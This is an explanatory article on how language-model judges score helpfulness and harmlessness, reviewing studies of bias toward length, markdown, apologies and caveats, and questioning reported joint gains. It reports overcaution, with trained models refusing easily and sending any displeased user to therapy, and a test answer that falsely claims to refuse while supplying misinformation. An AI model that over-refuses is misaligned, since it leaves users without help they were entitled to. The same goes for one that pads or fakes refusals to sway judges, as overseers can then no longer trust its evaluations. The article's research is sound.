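# Verbose, hedged and caveat-laden answers under language-model judges in helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons

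## How a model judges two answers, and what a joint gain is

Developers of chat assistants need to know whether a change in training has improved the answers, but open-ended questions have no answer key. Since 2023, many developers have used a second language model as a *judge*, prompting it to score an answer or choose between two. Safety researchers usually use a judge to assess *helpfulness*, or how well an answer serves the user, and *harmlessness*, or how safe the answer is. Papers on *safety training*, which is fine-tuning meant to make a model's answers less harmful, often report a *joint gain*, meaning that both scores went up. A joint gain is good news if the content of the answers improved, but much less so if the judge was responding to extra length, apologies and disclaimers.

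### From prompt to win rate

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that later prompts still copy. The prompt contains the user's question, two answers labelled A and B, and a *rubric*, the written instructions on what to grade. The rubric lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. The judge writes a short explanation and then a verdict of A, B or a tie. The rubric also includes an instruction not to let length influence the verdict, which is hard to reconcile with grading depth and level of detail, because adding either usually makes an answer longer.

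The order of the answers also affects the verdict. Zheng and colleagues took pairs of similar answers that GPT-3.5 had written to the same question and had each pair judged twice, once in each order. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%. The usual remedy is to run both orders and combine the results. Zheng and colleagues award a win only when an answer wins in both orders, and record a tie when the verdict flips. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends the same rule, or human review instead of a tie. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) instead pools the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A", "B" and "tie" over the two runs. Under both methods, an answer that wins once and loses once gets roughly half a win.

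The *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which a model's answer beats a baseline's. The baseline is often the same model before safety training. The win rate also depends on how ties are counted. With 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties, it is 50% if ties count as zero wins, 60% if each counts as half a win, and 62.5% if the researcher drops them. These results span 12.5 points, so readers can't interpret a win rate precisely if the paper omits its rule for ties.

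A judge can also grade one answer at a time, say from 1 to 10, and the researcher compares the averages. This scales better because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models, but Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss subtle differences and may shift when the judge model changes. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reviews earlier work which found that pairwise choice agrees better with human raters but is more easily swayed by verbosity and tone.

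Tripathi and colleagues measured that weakness by having a model rewrite the losing answer of a pair in an assertive, wordy or flattering style and counting how often the verdict changed. They told the model to leave the facts alone. Pairwise verdicts flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for single scores. They tested four Llama and Qwen judges but no GPT models, so the percentages may not apply to the judges that safety papers mostly use.

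Ties explain part of the gap. When Tripathi and colleagues compared answers that followed the formatting instructions equally well, single scoring gave identical marks in 85% to 93% of cases, while pairwise judges declared a tie in 2% to 7%. A judge that almost never declares a tie must use style to choose between otherwise equal answers. Single scores are coarser, which protects them from this effect but can also hide a small but real improvement.

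To connect scores with choices, researchers commonly suppose that each answer has an underlying score *s*, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses this logistic formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, to train *reward models*, networks that output a single number for how strongly people would prefer an answer. If A's score exceeds B's by 1, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. If two answers have the same content but the style of one adds 0.5 to its score from the judge, that answer wins 62% of the time instead of 50%. Adding the same 0.5 to a lead of 1 from content raises the win rate from 73% to 82%, a smaller increase, so style affects the win rate most when the contents are close in quality.

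The *s* in the formula is inferred and has its own scale, so a one-point lead on a judge's 1-to-10 scale does not imply a 73% win rate. Some papers report Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, which use the same scale multiplied by a constant. One unit of *s* is about 174 Elo points, using the conversion in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022).

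### Why researchers expected a trade-off

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, aimed for an assistant that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Bai and colleagues (2022) then collected human preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, paid raters asked a model for assistance and picked the more helpful of two replies. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the raters decide what helpfulness and harmlessness meant.

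Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on only one of these sets did far worse than chance on the other, because declining a dangerous request is perfectly safe but gives the user no help. Bai and colleagues point out that models also learn to give replies like "I can't answer that" easily, since they only have to recognise the request as harmful. At one stage, their models recommended therapy or professional help to users who had expressed any displeasure at all.

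Newer work still finds a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, trained 54 small reward models on helpfulness data, harmlessness data or both. The mixed models often did worse than the specialised ones. Of the answers that at least one specialised model scored correctly, the mixed models scored 57% correctly on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) studies models that act through tools, and reports that safety and helpfulness moved in opposite directions across training set-ups (R² = 0.77). Optimising for both together only moved the model along the same trade-off line, even though the training data contained a simple strategy that did well on both, which was to gather information and offer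 the user clear options without acting.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines "safety tax" as a loss of general performance that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" bring. That seems too strong, since Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict less in larger models. When they raised the weight on harmlessness tenfold, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model of 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in one of 52 billion. This is also a reason to be cautious about results from small reward models. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) goes further and treats harmlessness as a component of helpfulness, so that methods should aim to raise both.

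Tanwar and Atanasova report a result that seems to support that view but could also be explained by a bias towards less helpful-looking answers. Their harmlessness-trained models beat the helpfulness-trained ones on adversarial helpfulness tests, where the wrong answer looks good on the surface, and they interpret this as robustness. But the same harmlessness-trained models scored only 18% on an easy test of ordinary helpfulness, where guessing would score 50%. A model that tends to pick the less helpful-looking answer will do well wherever the better answer looks worse, even if it judges no more carefully.

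A joint gain is possible, and how surprising it is depends on where the model started. A weak model has room to improve on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A stronger one may learn to tell dangerous questions from merely alarming ones and stop refusing the latter, or it may start to explain its refusals. In each case a reader could point to the sentences that got better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) reports a joint gain, with GPT-4 win rates of 87% on helpfulness and 81% on harmlessness. Dai and colleagues report another, which human raters confirmed.

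What each score measures also depends on the wording of the rubric. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses about the simplest wording, with one prompt asking which response is more helpful and another asking which is more harmless. The harmlessness rubric in *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) reserves higher grades for answers that "follow the user's instructions and provide harmless information", so the harmlessness score partly measures helpfulness. When rubrics overlap like this, both scores can rise together because they partly measure the same thing. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) requests both scores in a single reply, so the judge's overall impression could influence both. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reports separate scores and an overall GPT-5.1 verdict that puts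 harmlessness first. A win on such a verdict cannot establish a joint gain, since a large improvement in safety might outweigh a loss of helpfulness.

### One question, four answers

Four features of cautious answers are easy to confuse. Suppose a user asks whether ibuprofen is all right for a tension headache, and the plain answer is "Yes. Ibuprofen is a common treatment for tension headaches. Follow the dose on the packet." The question and the variants below are invented.

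| Feature | The answer with that feature | Change from the plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Caveat | "Yes. Ibuprofen is a common treatment for tension headaches. Follow the dose on the packet. This is general information and does not replace medical advice." | Adds a disclaimer to an intact answer |
| Hedge | "Possibly. I think ibuprofen may be a common treatment for tension headaches. Follow the dose on the packet." | Lowers the stated confidence |
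| Apology | "I'm sorry that I can only answer in general terms. Yes. Ibuprofen is a common treatment for tension headaches. Follow the dose on the packet." | Adds an expression of regret |
| Refusal | "I can't advise on medication. Please ask a pharmacist." | Removes the answer |

Real answers mix these features. Refusals often open with an apology, so a researcher who counts the word "sorry" may really be counting refusals. Hedges pose a different problem, because stated confidence is itself a claim. The word "possibly" is accurate when the evidence is thin, but it misinforms the reader when the fact is well established.

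Bias toward caveats is the hardest to test for, because some caveats are useful. If the disclaimer in the table were replaced with "Do not take it if you have had a stomach ulcer," the answer would still be longer than the plain one and still carry a warning. But for some readers that warning would be the most useful sentence in the answer, so a judge that rewards it isn't making a mistake. A test for bias therefore has to use padding that tells the user nothing, or include the same useful warning in both answers.

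### Two standards of bias

Researchers call a judge biased on two different grounds. One is a test of invariance: the verdict should not change when the content does not. Tripathi and colleagues write it formally. Let *x* be the question, *y* an answer, *p* the criterion in the rubric, and *R* the judge's verdict. Add a feature *f* that has no bearing on *p*, which turns *y* into *y_f* with *p(y) = p(y_f)*. The judge is biased if

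$$R(y \mid x, p) \neq R(y_f \mid x, p)$$

*Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) applies the same idea to pairs. If the better answer wins before a superficial change to the worse one, it should still win afterwards. But it is hard to show that the change didn't affect quality. Tripathi and colleagues could use a program to check whether answers followed formatting instructions, but no program can determine whether two answers about ibuprofen are equally helpful.

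The alternative standard is human preference. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) calls approximating it a key objective of using language models as judges, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) notes that researchers often measure a judge's performance by its correlation with human choices. Model judges gained credibility when Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts about as often as the experts agreed with one another. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. Including ties, the rates were 66% and 63%.

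The well-known 80% agreement figure is dated and comes from one early judge. Agreement ranged from about 70% for models of similar quality to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, and a comparison of a model before and after safety training may well fall at the lower end. Zheng and colleagues also state that their work largely neglects safety, so the 80% figure does not show that harmlessness scores are reliable. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) cites findings that repeated runs of the same prompt give different scores and that strong agreement does not guarantee a valid judgment.

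The two standards can disagree because people also have preferences about style. Suppose that human raters pick the longer of two equally informative answers 60% of the time. A judge that does the same matches human preference but fails the invariance test, and a judge that ignores length does the reverse. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) observes more generally that judges show biases even where their verdicts align with human ones. Human judgments are also noisy. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between their own researchers and the paid raters, who often preferred replies containing web links that did not work. Dai and colleagues' raters agreed with one another 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, but only 62% when they had to give one overall preference.

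The right standard for a judge depends on the claim. A company that wants to know whether users will like a new model can reasonably look for a judge that agrees with users. A paper that claims safer and more useful content needs a judge that passes the invariance test. Agreement with humans is not a substitute, because they may reward the same padding.

### Four claims in place of one

The common complaint is that judges like long, cautious answers, and that this inflates joint gains. It bundles together four claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

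- Extra length raises the helpfulness score.
- Extra length raises the harmlessness score.
- Added caveats raise the helpfulness score.
- Added caveats raise the harmlessness score.

Evidence for one effect on a judge's scores does not establish another. *Verbosity bias* is a judge's preference for the longer answer when the extra length adds nothing. A test for it applies only to the kind of score the researcher requested, and the early length tests by Zheng and colleagues asked about general quality, not safety. Caveats also add words, so an experiment that inserts a disclaimer needs a control answer, padded to the same length with neutral filler, to separate the effect of caution from the effect of length.

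The sign of a style feature's effect on each score matters as much as its size. Suppose a caveat adds 0.5 to the underlying harmlessness score and subtracts 0.5 from the helpfulness score. By the logistic formula, an answer with the caveat would beat one with equal content but no caveat 62% of the time on harmlessness and 38% of the time on helpfulness, which would look like a trade-off. Style alone produces an apparent joint gain only if one feature raises both scores, or if safety training introduces several features whose combined effect on each score is positive.

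## Testing whether a judge favours longer answers

Researchers have tested the first of these four claims, that extra length raises the helpfulness score, most often. They usually ask the judge which answer is better overall, so the results are evidence about helpfulness rather than harmlessness.

### Four tests

In the simplest test, the tester pads an answer by adding a restatement of part of it, then asks the judge to compare the padded version with the original. The padded version contains nothing new and takes longer to read, so a judge that prefers it has made a clear mistake. However, repetition is easy to spot, and a judge that detects it may still prefer an answer with better-written padding.

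A subtler test is to have a language model rewrite the whole answer at greater length while keeping its meaning, which is closer to the real difference between a verbose model and a terse one. The rewriting model may add a helpful example or drop a detail, so someone has to read the pairs and check that the content matches. If it does, the right verdict is a tie, or perhaps a win for the shorter answer.

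Truncation removes the end of a complete answer, so the longer version, unlike a padded one, contains more content and should win. A judge that only counted words would also pass, so truncation can't detect verbosity bias on its own. It is still useful as a control, because a judge with no preference between padded and plain answers might be insensitive to content, and truncation would expose that.

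Researchers can also skip the rewriting and use natural data. They take existing pairs of answers and calculate the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict. This is cheap and covers thousands of realistic pairs, but it can't separate length from information. To see why, split A's lead over B on the underlying score *s* into a part for length and a part for content:

$$s_A - s_B = \beta\,\Delta L + \Delta Q$$

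Here Δ*L* is the difference in length, β is the judge's verbosity bias and Δ*Q* is the difference in content. In natural data, longer answers usually contain more. If each unit of extra length typically brings γ of extra content, then Δ*Q* = γΔ*L* + *e*, where *e* is whatever else differs between the answers, and

$$s_A - s_B = (\beta + \gamma)\,\Delta L + e$$

A tester can estimate only the sum β + γ from the verdicts. If γ is 0.3 and β is zero, the judge is unbiased but will still tend to choose longer answers. If γ is 0.3 and β is −0.3, its verdicts won't correlate with length even though it penalises length. Padding and rewriting avoid this problem by making Δ*Q* zero, as long as the tester has kept the content the same.

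### Early results

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran the repetition test on 23 answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased list in front of the original, so an answer with five items now had ten. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of 23 cases (91.3%), and GPT-4 did so in 2 of 23 (8.7%). The judges always returned a tie for two identical answers, so they could recognise equality when it was obvious. With only 23 answers, GPT-4's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%, but the gap between GPT-4 and the other two is much too large to be chance.

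Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style over Substance*, tested length against accuracy by having crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-written answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors did better than answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors. This seems worse than a preference for padding, since factual errors hurt an answer's rating less than brevity did. But a very short answer also leaves things out, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length. Human raters contributed to the pattern too.

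*Justice or Prejudice?* describes a rewriting test on 500 mathematics and science questions. GPT-4-Turbo wrote a better and a worse answer to each, a language model lengthened one of them, and the researchers counted how often the judge's verdict stayed the same. The verdict held in 97.7% of cases for GPT-4o and 88.4% for Qwen2, the least stable of the six judges. When the researchers repeated a prompt unchanged, the verdicts agreed in 97.0% to 99.9% of cases. With that noise subtracted, lengthening changed 2% to 11% of verdicts, depending on the judge.

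Those figures probably understate the effect in a close comparison, because one answer in each pair was clearly better. The measure also does not distinguish changes towards the longer answer from changes away from it, and some of the judges were biased against very long answers.

### Padding and truncation together

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, combined rewriting with truncation. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote short answers to 50 questions and then expanded them with elaboration but no new facts. The questions covered mathematics, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. The short versions averaged 64 words and the expansions 178, about 2.8 times as many. Five judges chose A, B or a tie, and Soumik calculated a bias score:

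$$b = P(\text{judge prefers the longer}) - P(\text{judge prefers the shorter})$$

A score of 0 means no net preference, and 1 means the longer answer always wins. For the truncation control, Soumik cut 25 complete answers, averaging 485 words, to about 40% of their length. The study also measured a preference for markdown, the code that produces headings, bullet points and bold type.

| Judge | Bias to longer answer, plain prompt | Bias to longer answer, combined prompt | Chose complete over truncated answer | Bias to markdown |
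|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% | +0.68 |

The last two columns are for the plain prompt. The combined prompt instructs the judge to reason step by step and give marks on five criteria, and each comparison is run in both answer orders.

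Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favour longer answers. If each tie counts as half a win, a score of +0.44 corresponds to a 72% win rate for the longer answer. With Llama as the judge, a model could therefore reach a 72% win rate against its earlier version just by writing longer answers.

The scores near zero are harder to interpret. With 50 pairs and no ties, chance can move an unbiased judge's score by about 0.28 in either direction. Claude's −0.12 comes from a net difference of six pairs, which isn't good evidence that it prefers concise answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash's +0.24 also falls within that margin, although its score was higher under the other prompts. The truncation results are most useful for GPT-4o and Claude. Both almost always chose the complete answer, so their low scores on padding don't come from ignoring content.

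In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, Gemini's "expansion" came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted whichever answer was actually longer as the long one, so the lengths are labelled correctly, but only 34 pairs test padding. An earlier version of the analysis confused an answer's position with its length. Soumik's list of main claims still includes that version's claim that all the judges prefer concise answers, although the corrected values in the table contradict it.

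For GPT-4o and Claude, the prompt mattered as much as the choice of judge. When Soumik asked only for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. The combined prompt raised both scores slightly further. Its criteria include completeness and depth of reasoning, and a judge may rate an answer higher on these when it elaborates without adding anything.

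The combined prompt also improved most judges' agreement with people. Soumik measured this on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for which Zheng and colleagues had collected expert votes between models' answers. Claude's agreement with the votes rose from 58% to 69.5%. Agreement and the preference for length both rose for four of the five judges and both fell slightly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though several of these changes are small enough to be noise. Still, a developer who chose the prompt that gave the best agreement with people would often have chosen the one that made the judge favour padding more.

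### Formatting as well as length

Formatting affected most of Soumik's judges more than length did. Each judge saw the same content in markdown and in plain prose, in both orders, and four of the five strongly favoured markdown. Llama scored slightly lower for markdown (+0.40) than for length (+0.44), contrary to Soumik's conclusion that formatting bias exceeds verbosity bias in every judge.

A preference for markdown might be reasonable if it makes answers easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each compared the same 30 pairs, with the order shuffled. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On those pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. The two people agreed on only 53% of pairs, so neither format had an obvious advantage. But one was the author, and two raters can't establish what readers in general prefer. The judges' preference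 also varied with the subject. Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and had no net preference in creative writing, which suggests that some of this preference may reflect real usefulness.

If the longer version of an answer also adds headings or bullet points, the test can't separate the effect of length from the effect of formatting. For a judge like Claude Sonnet 4, formatting could easily have a larger effect than length. The tester should therefore keep the formatting the same in both versions.

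### A near-zero correlation for 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) reach a much more reassuring conclusion in *Reliability without Validity*. They tested 21 judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 2,391 pairs of answers from MT-Bench. They define verbosity bias as the Pearson correlation between the verdict and the length of answer A minus the length of answer B. The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. GPT-4o-mini had the highest value, 0.0103, and all but three judges were below 0.005. They conclude that verbosity no longer needs a prominent place in checks of pairwise judges, but warn that they tried only one rubric.

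These values look too low to be right. Even a judge with no verbosity bias should show some correlation if the people it agrees with tend to choose longer answers. The judges matched the human vote on 79% to 85% of pairs, ignoring human ties. Suppose that people chose the longer answer 60% of the time, and that a judge agreed with them 83% of the time regardless of length. The judge would then choose the longer answer in

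$$0.60 \times 0.83 + 0.40 \times 0.17 \approx 57\%$$

of pairs. If the analysis recorded only which answer was longer, the correlation would be about 0.13, more than ten times the highest value in the study.

The 60% is an assumption, because Norman and colleagues don't report how length relates to the human votes on these pairs. But there is evidence from elsewhere that people respond to length. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that model rankings in Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models, changed after the team controlled for length and markdown. In the earlier formula, if γ is positive on MT-Bench, a correlation near zero requires β to be negative and almost exactly the same size. It would be a strange coincidence for 21 different judges to penalise length by just enough to cancel the value of the extra content.

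A simple coding mistake could also produce these values. Suppose one answer has 300 words and the other 100, and the judge picks the longer one in both orders. A win for A counts as +1 and a win for B as −1.

| Order | Verdict | Length of A minus B, recalculated | Length difference left unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer first | A (+1) | +200 | +200 |
| Longer answer second | B (−1) | −200 | +200 |

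If the software recalculates the length difference, the longer answer wins both times and the pair adds to the correlation. If it leaves the difference at +200 both times, it records one win and one loss for the same value and the two cancel, so a judge that always chose the longer answer would have a correlation of zero.

Norman and colleagues don't state how they coded verdicts and ties or how they pooled the two orders, so we can't tell from their description whether this cancellation happened. If it did, only pairs whose verdict changed with the order would still contribute, which is about 10% of MT-Bench pairs for the average judge. Random variation in those pairs would give correlations of around √(0.10/2391), or 0.006, which is close to what they report. With correct coding and a true correlation of zero, chance would typically move each value by about 1/√2391, or 0.02, so 21 values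 below 0.011 would be surprising. But the judges all assessed the same pairs, so their errors overlap, and the small values are grounds for suspicion, not proof. Soumik's early confusion of position and length shows how easily this kind of error can happen.

The comparison with older research doesn't help much either. Norman and colleagues contrast their values with work from 2023 in which, by their account, these effects explained 20% to 40% of the variance. The share of variance explained is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of about 0.45 explains 20%, while a correlation of 0.0103 explains about 0.01%. Taken literally, these figures would mean that the share explained by verbosity bias had shrunk almost 2,000-fold, even in GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024.

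All five of Soumik's judges are also among the 21, but the two sets of results disagree. Llama 3.3 70B, which preferred padding most strongly, has a correlation of only 0.0011. Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred shorter answers, has the highest of the five at 0.0035. Even if the coding is correct, these correlations don't show which judges resist padding.

### Which judges still show the bias

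The evidence of a bias towards longer answers is strongest for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which favoured the longer answer under every prompt for which Soumik reports a score. Gemini 2.5 Flash probably has the same bias. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable preference under the plain prompt, but GPT-4o showed one when Soumik asked it to reason first, so readers can't rule the bias out if a paper describes its judge only as "GPT-4o". GPT-4's good result on repeated lists doesn't show that its successors are free of the bias, because those lists were a much cruder form of padding.

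It is still unclear whether newer judges, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, favour longer answers. Of these measurements, only Norman and colleagues' correlations cover them. The team also suppressed built-in reasoning where it could, and GPT-4o's behaviour suggests that reasoning may increase the preference for length.

Norman and colleagues plan to release the individual verdicts, so anyone could match each length to its answer in both orders and calculate the same correlation for the human votes. If the judges' correlation were well above the human one, the judges would probably be giving extra credit for length. If the two were similar, both judges and humans could still favour padding, which only pairs with matched content could reveal.

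## Testing whether apologies and caveats raise the harmlessness score

The length tests above mostly measured general quality, not safety. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested whether 11 judges rate an answer as safer when it is longer or contains an apology.

Specialist annotators wrote 576 prompts about five areas of harm, and the researchers collected answers from five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B. This gave them 2,303 pairs of answers, half of which (1,152) concern child sexual abuse material. The rest concern sexually explicit content (484), toxicity (428), misinformation (131) and self-harm (108). An average over all the pairs is therefore weak evidence about misinformation or self-harm.

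Each judge received a request and two answers, and replied either that one answer was safer or that the two tied. The prompt included two worked examples and an instruction not to explain the choice, but it did not define "safer".

### Adding an apology

The researchers added the same apologetic sentence to the start of many different answers, left the rest of each answer unchanged, and measured the effect in two ways.

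In *tie detection*, the judge compares an answer with an altered copy of it. The correct verdict is a tie, because both versions contain the same harmful content, if any. The result is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy wins minus the percentage the original wins, so +100 means the copy with the apology always wins and 0 means no net preference.

The *win-rate shift* is closer to a real evaluation. The judge compares answers from two different models, and the researchers calculate each model's win rate. They then add the apology to every answer from one model and measure how many percentage points its win rate changes. They repeat this for the other model and average the two results.

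| Judge | Apology, tie detection | Apology, win-rate shift | Longer wording, tie detection | Longer wording, win-rate shift | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | −25 | −1 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | −14 | −1 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | −9 | −1 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | −12 | −1 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | +8 | 0 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | +1 | 0 | 66% |
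| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | −5 | 0 | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | −22 | −2 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | −5 | −1 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | +8 | −1 | 62% |

Nine of the 11 judges clearly preferred the apologetic copy, and GPT-4 Turbo chose it almost every time. Command R preferred the other copy, and only Command R Plus treated the two as nearly equal. The win-rate shifts are much smaller but follow a similar pattern, at 15 points for GPT-4 Turbo, 13 for GPT-4o and −8 for Command R. When the researchers repeated a run unchanged, no judge's win rates moved by more than 0.6 points, so the larger shifts aren't noise.

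For some judges, the order of the answers mattered even more than the apology. Order moved Claude 3 Haiku's win rates by 29 points, so the researchers averaged the apology results over both orders. In four of the five model families, the apology shifted larger judges less than smaller ones. The exception was the GPT-4 family, where it shifted every judge by 12 to 15 points.

### Why tie detection exaggerates the effect

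A score of +97 seems to imply that GPT-4 Turbo cared about little except the apology. In fact it only shows that the judge chose the apology very consistently when it had nothing else to go on. To see the difference, let *q* be answer A's lead over answer B from content, and let *a* be the amount that an apology adds to A's score. Ignoring ties, a judge that always picks the higher score will choose A whenever

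$$q + a > 0$$

In tie detection the content is identical, so *q* is zero and A wins whenever *a* is positive, regardless of its size. If the judge can return a tie, *a* also has to be large enough for the judge to detect, but any increase beyond that doesn't change the result.

When the answers come from different models, the apology changes the verdict only if A would otherwise have lost narrowly:

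$$\text{win-rate shift} = P(-a < q < 0)$$

On this reading, an apology was enough to decide roughly 15% of GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons. In the rest, A was already ahead or too far behind for the apology to help.

The 15-point shift could also be larger or smaller in a paper on safety training. One model's answers before and after training are probably more alike than the answers of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, so more pairs would be close enough for an apology to decide, and the shift could be larger. But the researchers added the apology to every answer. If training added one to only a fifth of the answers, and those pairs were no closer than average, a shift of 15 points would shrink to 3. To estimate how much apologies contributed to a reported win rate, a reader needs to know how often each model apologised and how close the pairs were.

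### An apology that was also a refusal

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant give an example in which the user requests ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The altered answer begins "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" and then provides the tweets. That sentence both apologizes and falsely claims to refuse. The judges may have responded to either part, and the results can't show which.

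Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest that judges have learned to associate apologies with safe answers, because models usually apologise when they refuse unsafe requests. But the researchers also tested a closing offer to help with something else, which they chose partly because it often follows a refusal. Its effect was much weaker, from −17 to +10 in tie detection and no more than 2 points on any win rate. If judges rewarded everything that often accompanies a refusal, the closing offer should have done better. The claim to have refused may therefore matter more than the polite tone, although a sentence at the end of an answer might also influence judges less than one at the beginning. A follow-up test could add "I'm sorry" and "I cannot respond to this" separately, and compare both with a neutral sentence of the same length.

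Adding a made-up authoritative source, which might also make an answer look responsible, lowered win rates with the judges by up to 8 points and raised none.

Real answers rarely combine a refusal with harmful content. *Do-Not-Answer* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected responses from six models to 939 questions that a responsible model should not simply answer. Among the 1,878 responses from the two least safe models, ChatGLM2 and Vicuna, it describes about 13 that declined to help or objected to the question but gave harmful content anyway. More often, an apology comes with a genuine refusal. If safety training replaces a harmful answer with "I'm sorry, I can't help with that", the new answer is safer, and a judge would be right to prefer it even if the judge is also biased towards apologies. The bias therefore matters most when the apology doesn't replace anything, such as when a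 model apologises for its limits and then gives the same information as before.

### Longer wording did not look safer

To test length, the researchers had Command R make answers wordier without changing their meaning or adding information. In tie detection, seven of the 11 judges tended to choose the shorter version as safer, and the other four had scores between 0 and +8. Win rates moved by at most about 2 points, never in favour of the longer wording. By contrast, Soumik found that some judges of general quality preferred longer answers, although most of the judges in the two studies were different.

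The worked examples in the judge's prompt may explain part of the result. One shows a 37-word answer beside a 61-word rewording of it and gives "Tie" as the correct verdict, which effectively supplied the judges with the answer to the length test. The prompt contained no such example for apologies. A safety paper that uses a prompt without the length example could find a stronger preference for longer or shorter answers.

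The rewording may also have changed how harmful some answers were. In the chemtrail example, the original tweet calls the evidence "clear", while the wordier version calls it "irrefutable". It is reasonable to score the second version as less safe because it makes a false claim more forcefully. Some of the apparent penalty for length could be a correct response to a more persuasive harmful answer. Command R also wrote the longer versions, so its small preference for them (+8) might be a preference for its own writing.

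### Agreement with people did not predict robustness

In these tests, a judge's agreement with human raters did not reliably predict whether an apology would affect its verdicts. GPT-4o and Mistral Large both agreed with people on 68% of pairs, but the apology moved GPT-4o's win rates by 13 points and Mistral Large's by 1. Command R and Command R Plus both agreed with people on 62%, but Command R's win rates shifted by −8 points and Command R Plus's by +1.

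Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain why this can happen. If most of the answers that people labelled safe contain an apology, a judge can agree with people just by looking for apologies. It will fail on unsafe answers that apologize and safe answers that don't. A higher agreement rate on the same data wouldn't reveal the problem.

The agreement rates are also hard to interpret as a measure of safety judgement, because the human raters had slightly different instructions from the judges. When two answers were equally safe, the researchers encouraged the raters to pick the better-quality one, whereas the judges were supposed to declare a tie, so the instructions themselves caused some disagreement. Agreement also varied by subject. No individual judge reached 60% on self-harm, while the best reached 78% on child sexual abuse material.

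All 11 judges date from 2023 and 2024. Newer models may be more or less sensitive to apologies, so a researcher who uses a current model has to repeat the test. Repeating tie detection takes little work because it needs only a sample of answers and one added sentence.

### What is known about caveats

A bias towards apologies doesn't establish a bias towards caveats, especially when the apology is also worded as a refusal. The direct evidence on caveats is more reassuring. *Style Over Substance* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026; not the 2023 paper by Wu and Aji) found that adding pure commentary to an unchanged answer reversed an average of about 2% or less of correct safety verdicts, even for the most affected judges.

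A judge's verdict is easier to keep stable when each answer is clearly safe or clearly unsafe than when the judge chooses between two similar answers, so a caveat too weak to turn "unsafe" into "safe" might still decide a close comparison. The most informative test would compare an answer that has an empty disclaimer with a copy padded to the same length, but none of these studies reports one. Other changes of style have had mixed effects. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that rewriting answers as stories made safety judges less accurate, while rewriting them as bullet points made them slightly more accurate.

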